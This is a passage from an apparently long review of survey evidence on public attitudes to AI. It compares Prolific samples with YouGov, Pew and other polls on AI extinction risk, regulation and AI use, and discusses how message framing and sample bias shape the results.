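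Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses: that the reading had an effect and that it had none. A large factor in favour of no effect is evidence that little changed, whereas a factor near one means that the data favour neither hypothesis. A high p-value does not distinguish between these two cases. When the researchers combined the data for both technologies, the results for the human-like wording favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

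The Doomsday articles changed some opinions. Readers saw AI's impact on society less positively (the evidence favoured a change by about 147,000 to one) and had less faith in safety testing (about 37 to one). The evidence favoured no change, by seven to one, in their views on whether AI would replace human workers. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though that topic was much closer to the subject of the articles.

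Part of the change in answers about safety testing could come from the questions, because the survey asked different ones before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. The other four groups answered the same questions and could have served as a control, but the researchers compared Doomsday readers' later answers only with their earlier ones. They also excluded people who failed a comprehension test after reading, which removed 38 of the 200 people given the plainly worded articles on language models and 25 of the 200 given the human-like version. These exclusions came after random assignment, so the remaining groups may differ in ways that the assignment had evened out.

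*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages on six themes to find which content works best for campaigners. A panel aggregator, rather than Prolific, supplied the 1,063 American respondents from five panel providers in October 2025. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages at random and chose the most and the least compelling. This forces people to choose between concerns, which Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales do not. Jobs was the most compelling theme, and children also did well. Extinction was the weakest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

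Trippenbach and colleagues, who include Seismic Foundation staff and want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for doing so. Their test only shows which messages people find more compelling than others. The weakest of the six could still change minds, as the Doomsday articles did on some questions. The researchers also did not record whether anyone went on to sign a petition or contact a representative. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their work with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

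## How the results compare with YouGov and probability panels

Prolific and another panel may give different results because different people answered, or because the researchers worded the question differently, offered different answer options or asked in a different month. To isolate the effect of the panel, researchers would have to ask Prolific and YouGov members identical questions about AI at the same time, and no published study appears to have done so. The comparison with Ipsos in *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* is the closest. Most of the other evidence comes from pairs of surveys that differ in several ways at once.

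### A Prolific poll modelled on YouGov's

Rethink Priorities based its April 2023 poll on questions that YouGov, Monmouth University and others had recently asked Americans. It recruited 2,523 adults on Prolific, analysed the answers of 2,444 and used MRP to estimate the views of all American adults.

| Question | Rethink Priorities | Earlier poll |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose | YouGov: 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
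| Extinction from AI | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 | YouGov: 44% very or somewhat likely, no time limit |
| Federal agency to regulate AI | 70% yes, 21% no | Monmouth: 55% favour, 41% oppose |
| Effect of AI overall | 48% more good, 31% more harm, 19% equal | Monmouth: 9% more good, 41% more harm, 46% equal |

The pause question referred to an open letter of March 2023 in which technology leaders called for a pause. Rethink Priorities polled within about a month of the letter, so its question and YouGov's were asked at most a few weeks apart. Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed, whereas one YouGov version said more than 1,000 had, and it added that other leaders disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggests that this wording lowered support. YouGov's results cast some doubt on that explanation,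 because one of its three versions also mentioned opposition, yet 60% of respondents were in favour and 21% against, much like the results for the other two.

Answer options do not fully explain the gap either. Rethink Priorities estimated that a fifth of adults were neutral, but among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause in its poll and 74% in the YouGov version that mentioned opposition. The sample may explain some of the difference. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, so a panel with too many of them would understate support. Prolific's liberal lean is an unlikely cause, because Rethink Priorities found no difference in support by party.

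The questions about extinction differed too much to allow a comparison of the samples. YouGov set no time limit, so someone who expected AI to wipe out humanity in 500 years could truthfully answer "very likely". When Rethink Priorities extended the period from 10 years to 50, the share of the same respondents answering at least "moderately likely" on the same scale more than doubled. Rethink Priorities' scale also included "slightly likely", which some people who told YouGov "somewhat likely" would probably have chosen.

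Results on worry are similarly hard to compare. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, while Rethink Priorities estimated that 28% worried at least a fair amount about AI in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities points out that people could call themselves "concerned" because they think extinction is probable, because it would be terrible, or because they feel anxious about it.

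Rethink Priorities also tested whether respondents were hiding their fears. It asked them to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people who are embarrassed by their own view will still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they held the view themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their fears, or people may overestimate how worried others are.

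The widest gap is on whether AI will do more good than harm, with 48% saying so in Rethink Priorities' survey and 9% in Monmouth's. Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations of good and harm, which probably drew some people away from the middle. But Monmouth had only 27 points more "equal" answers, and moving them all to "more good" would raise its figure to just 36%. Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap, because a random sample of 805, the size of Monmouth's, has a margin of error of about two points at 9%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suspects made people imagine something hostile. An excess of AI enthusiasts on Prolific could also have contributed.

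Enthusiasm for AI did not come with opposition to regulation. Rethink Priorities asked a question very similar to Monmouth's and found more support for a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Monmouth polled in January 2023, before the release of GPT-4 and the open letter, so opinion may have changed between the two surveys. A Harris-MITRE poll in November 2022 asked a broader question about government regulation and found 82% support.

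The ranking of dangers was similar across pollsters. Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. YouGov had people rate each danger separately, and nuclear weapons again came first, with AI below asteroids. The 4% may understate how seriously people took AI, because Rethink Priorities' question didn't count those who thought AI was the second most likely cause.

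### Which dangers Britons name

In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) of Rethink Priorities asked people on Prolific to name, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They analysed answers from 1,452 British adults, collected between 31 July and 2 August 2024. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. They weighted the sample by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election. YouGov asked Britons a similar question in 2023, but had them choose up to three dangers from a list.

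| Cause of extinction | Named unprompted, Prolific 2024 | Chosen from a list, YouGov 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The order is the same except that climate change and nuclear war swap places. This may be because Elsey and Moss counted "war" as a separate category when a respondent did not mention nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. The two categories together reached 75%.

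AI is the only one of the other dangers that fewer people named on Prolific (9%) than chose from YouGov's list (17%). These figures understate the difference, because about nine in ten of Elsey and Moss's respondents named three causes, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two on average. AI therefore made up roughly 3% of all answers on Prolific (9 ÷ 3) and 8.5% on YouGov (17 ÷ 2).

The date and the sample probably don't explain the lower figure on Prolific. AI received more public attention in 2024 than in 2023, and Prolific members tend to know more about AI than other people do, so both should have raised the figure. The question format is the more likely cause. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but fear looking silly. The limit of three answers also affects who names AI. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party,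 were the most likely to name it, possibly because they were much less likely to use one of their answers on climate change.

The 9% is lower than the 15% the Existential Risk Observatory had found among Americans on Prolific that April. Nationality could explain the gap, but so could differences in weighting and in what counted as naming AI.

### How much more Prolific members use and like AI

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) recruited Americans through Prolific for online discussions about how chatbots should answer questions on mental health. They matched the sample to the population on age, gender and political party, then compared its attitudes to AI with those in a 2023 national survey by Pew Research Center. Only 19% of the Prolific sample were more concerned than excited, against 52% in Pew's survey, and 29% were more excited than concerned, against 10%.

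The sample also had too many white people, slightly too many educated people and too few high earners, but correcting any one of these imbalances would not close the 33-point gap. People with no college education made up 31% of the sample and 38% of the population. Weighting by education would raise the concerned share from 19% to at most about 23%, and only if every concerned participant belonged to this group. Households with incomes above $150,000 made up 9% of the sample and 22% of the population. Even if all of those participants had been concerned, weighting by income would raise the share to only 31%, still far below Pew's figure.

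Some of the gap may come from the study rather than the panel. People who sign up to discuss chatbots probably like them more than most people do, and the setting in which Konya and colleagues asked the question may have affected their answers.

Prolific samples also contain far more AI users. Li and colleagues found that 85% of their American respondents had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of all American adults in the Pew figure they cite. They had started with a Prolific representative sample, so its quotas did little to prevent the imbalance.

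The British survey by Enock and Margetts also had too many users of large language models. About 93% of its respondents had used one, compared with 40% in a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. About 68% used one at least weekly, compared with 35% in the BBC survey. Regular users scored 19 points higher than other respondents on harms and benefits. If the BBC figure is right, correcting for the excess of regular users would lower the sample's average score from 56.7 to about 50.5, and the survey's mild optimism would almost disappear.

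Figures for AI use are hard to compare because people disagree about what counts as using AI. In February 2026, YouGov found that 63% of Americans had ever used AI and 23% used it regularly. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveys a probability panel, found that only 16% had not used or interacted with AI in the past month, suggesting that about 84% had. The two results are about 20 points apart, although neither pollster recruited through Prolific. The comparison between Li and colleagues and Pew is more reliable because both figures concern ChatGPT.

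Li and colleagues blame the imbalance in their sample partly on the study's title, "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", which probably attracted people interested in AI and may have put off those who avoid it. They had left failures and harms out of the recruitment message to avoid attracting people with bad experiences, but this did nothing to discourage enthusiasts. They suggest that future researchers leave AI out of the title. That would not remove the whole problem, since earlier research they cite found that Prolific participants know more about technology than the public does.

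### How far weighting can correct for this

Demographic weighting cannot remove the effect of having too many AI users in a sample. Enock and Margetts's 19-point gap remained after they allowed for age, gender, education and political orientation. Researchers could also weight by AI use, but they would need a reliable estimate of the share of the population that uses AI, and that share is changing quickly.

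The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, helps show how much difference AI use makes. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. The share was 40% among light users and 29% among people who had used it many times or almost every day.

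Non-users made up 21% of Annenberg's weighted sample. If they had made up only 7%, as in Li and colleagues' survey, and the ratio of light to heavy users had stayed the same, the negative share would have fallen from 39% to about 37%. In a sample of only heavy users, it would have been 29%, ten points below the actual result. Annenberg asked a different question from the one Pew and Konya and colleagues used, but differences this small suggest that AI use alone cannot explain a 33-point gap. People who join an AI study on Prolific may like AI more than other AI users do.

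Opinions on regulation vary less with AI use. In the same survey, 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Having too many AI users in a Prolific sample should therefore distort results on regulation less than results on AI's benefits.

For extinction, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI, which would make Prolific results too low. But MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, a summary of a YouGov survey from late 2024, reports that 36% of Americans, and 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, were concerned about AI ending the human race. If Prolific has too many people who say they know a great deal about AI, its results could be too high.

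### How opt-in panels compare with one another

Pew, which runs its own probability panel, has tested opt-in samples against benchmark figures on subjects such as smoking. It averaged the errors across many questions and reported the result in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Such an average covers a wide range of panels, and Prolific differs a good deal from some of them.

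*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compares samples totaling 13,053 people, who all took the same survey between June 2022 and November 2023. Two of the nine samples came from Prolific, one with demographic quotas and one without. The others came from Lucid, Forthright, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and several services run by CloudResearch; none came from YouGov. The researchers measured how carefully people answered and how closely each sample matched the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey.

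Both Prolific samples were in the top group for attentive and honest answers, but they matched the benchmark survey less closely on demographics and attitudes than Lucid and Forthright, which matched it best. Lucid's respondents were among the least careful. Two attention checks early in the survey improved the quality of answers without making the samples less representative.

The same study included two well-known survey experiments, one of which compared attitudes to spending on "welfare" and on "the poor". The welfare experiment's main effect appeared in every sample, but differences in the effect by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative samples. *Representativeness and Response Validity* reports that weighting recovered the average effects but not these differences. These results support using Prolific for experiments on AI messages, but give reason to doubt findings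 about which groups a message affects most.

A different weakness of YouGov is that some members spend much of their time on surveys. Researchers compared the web browsing records of 957 YouGov panel members, obtained in 2018, with those of 2,222 people from Lucid and 707 recruited through Facebook advertisements. Survey sites accounted for 24% of page visits in the YouGov group, 55% in the Lucid group and 10% in the Facebook group. About 15% of the YouGov members tried to take at least one questionnaire more than once, compared with 72% of the Lucid group and 27% of the Facebook group.

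The researchers looked for repeat attempts on eleven questionnaire platforms, which did not include YouGov's own. Their results therefore do not show that anyone answered a YouGov poll twice, and some of the repeat attempts they found may have failed. People who took a great many surveys answered faster than others, but their opinions were no less stable over time. The study did not cover Prolific, so it cannot show whether YouGov or Prolific has more of these frequent survey-takers.

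### American opinion in 2026

YouGov's question about AI ending the human race has a longer record than most. In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 American adults were very or somewhat concerned, and the share fell to 36% in late 2024. The share of people naming AI unprompted did not fall in the Existential Risk Observatory's Prolific surveys, so awareness and concern can change separately. Since 2023, concern in YouGov's polling has risen sharply among liberals, to 61%, and barely changed among conservatives.

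That split has made Prolific's political lean more important. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were only three points apart, so having too many liberals in a sample barely changed the result. With YouGov's 2023 figures, a sample of 70% liberals and 30% conservatives, leaving moderates aside, would give a result less than one point lower than an evenly split sample. With the 2026 figures, the result would be more than three points higher. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar divide by party. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

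Large gaps also appear between pollsters that do not use Prolific. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported, also in September, that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. That is 12 points higher than YouGov's figure for liberals alone. A gap that large between a Prolific survey and another poll would not, by itself, be evidence of a problem with Prolific.

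Pollsters have found more consistently that Americans want AI under tighter control. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it had done too much. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is not far from the support for a pause that both YouGov and Rethink Priorities found in 2023.

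Americans are less hopeful about AI's overall effect. Annenberg found that 18% expected a positive impact on the country over the next decade, 39% a negative one and 35% an equal mixture. Opinion varied by subject. In the centre's spring survey, 57% expected AI to benefit medical research, while in the summer 58% expected it to harm employment and 69% privacy.

Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys. Among the 1,241 people who answered both, it rose by 12.5 points, which shows that people changed their minds and that the overall rise wasn't just due to different people taking part. The Existential Risk Observatory's series on Prolific has no published check of this kind.
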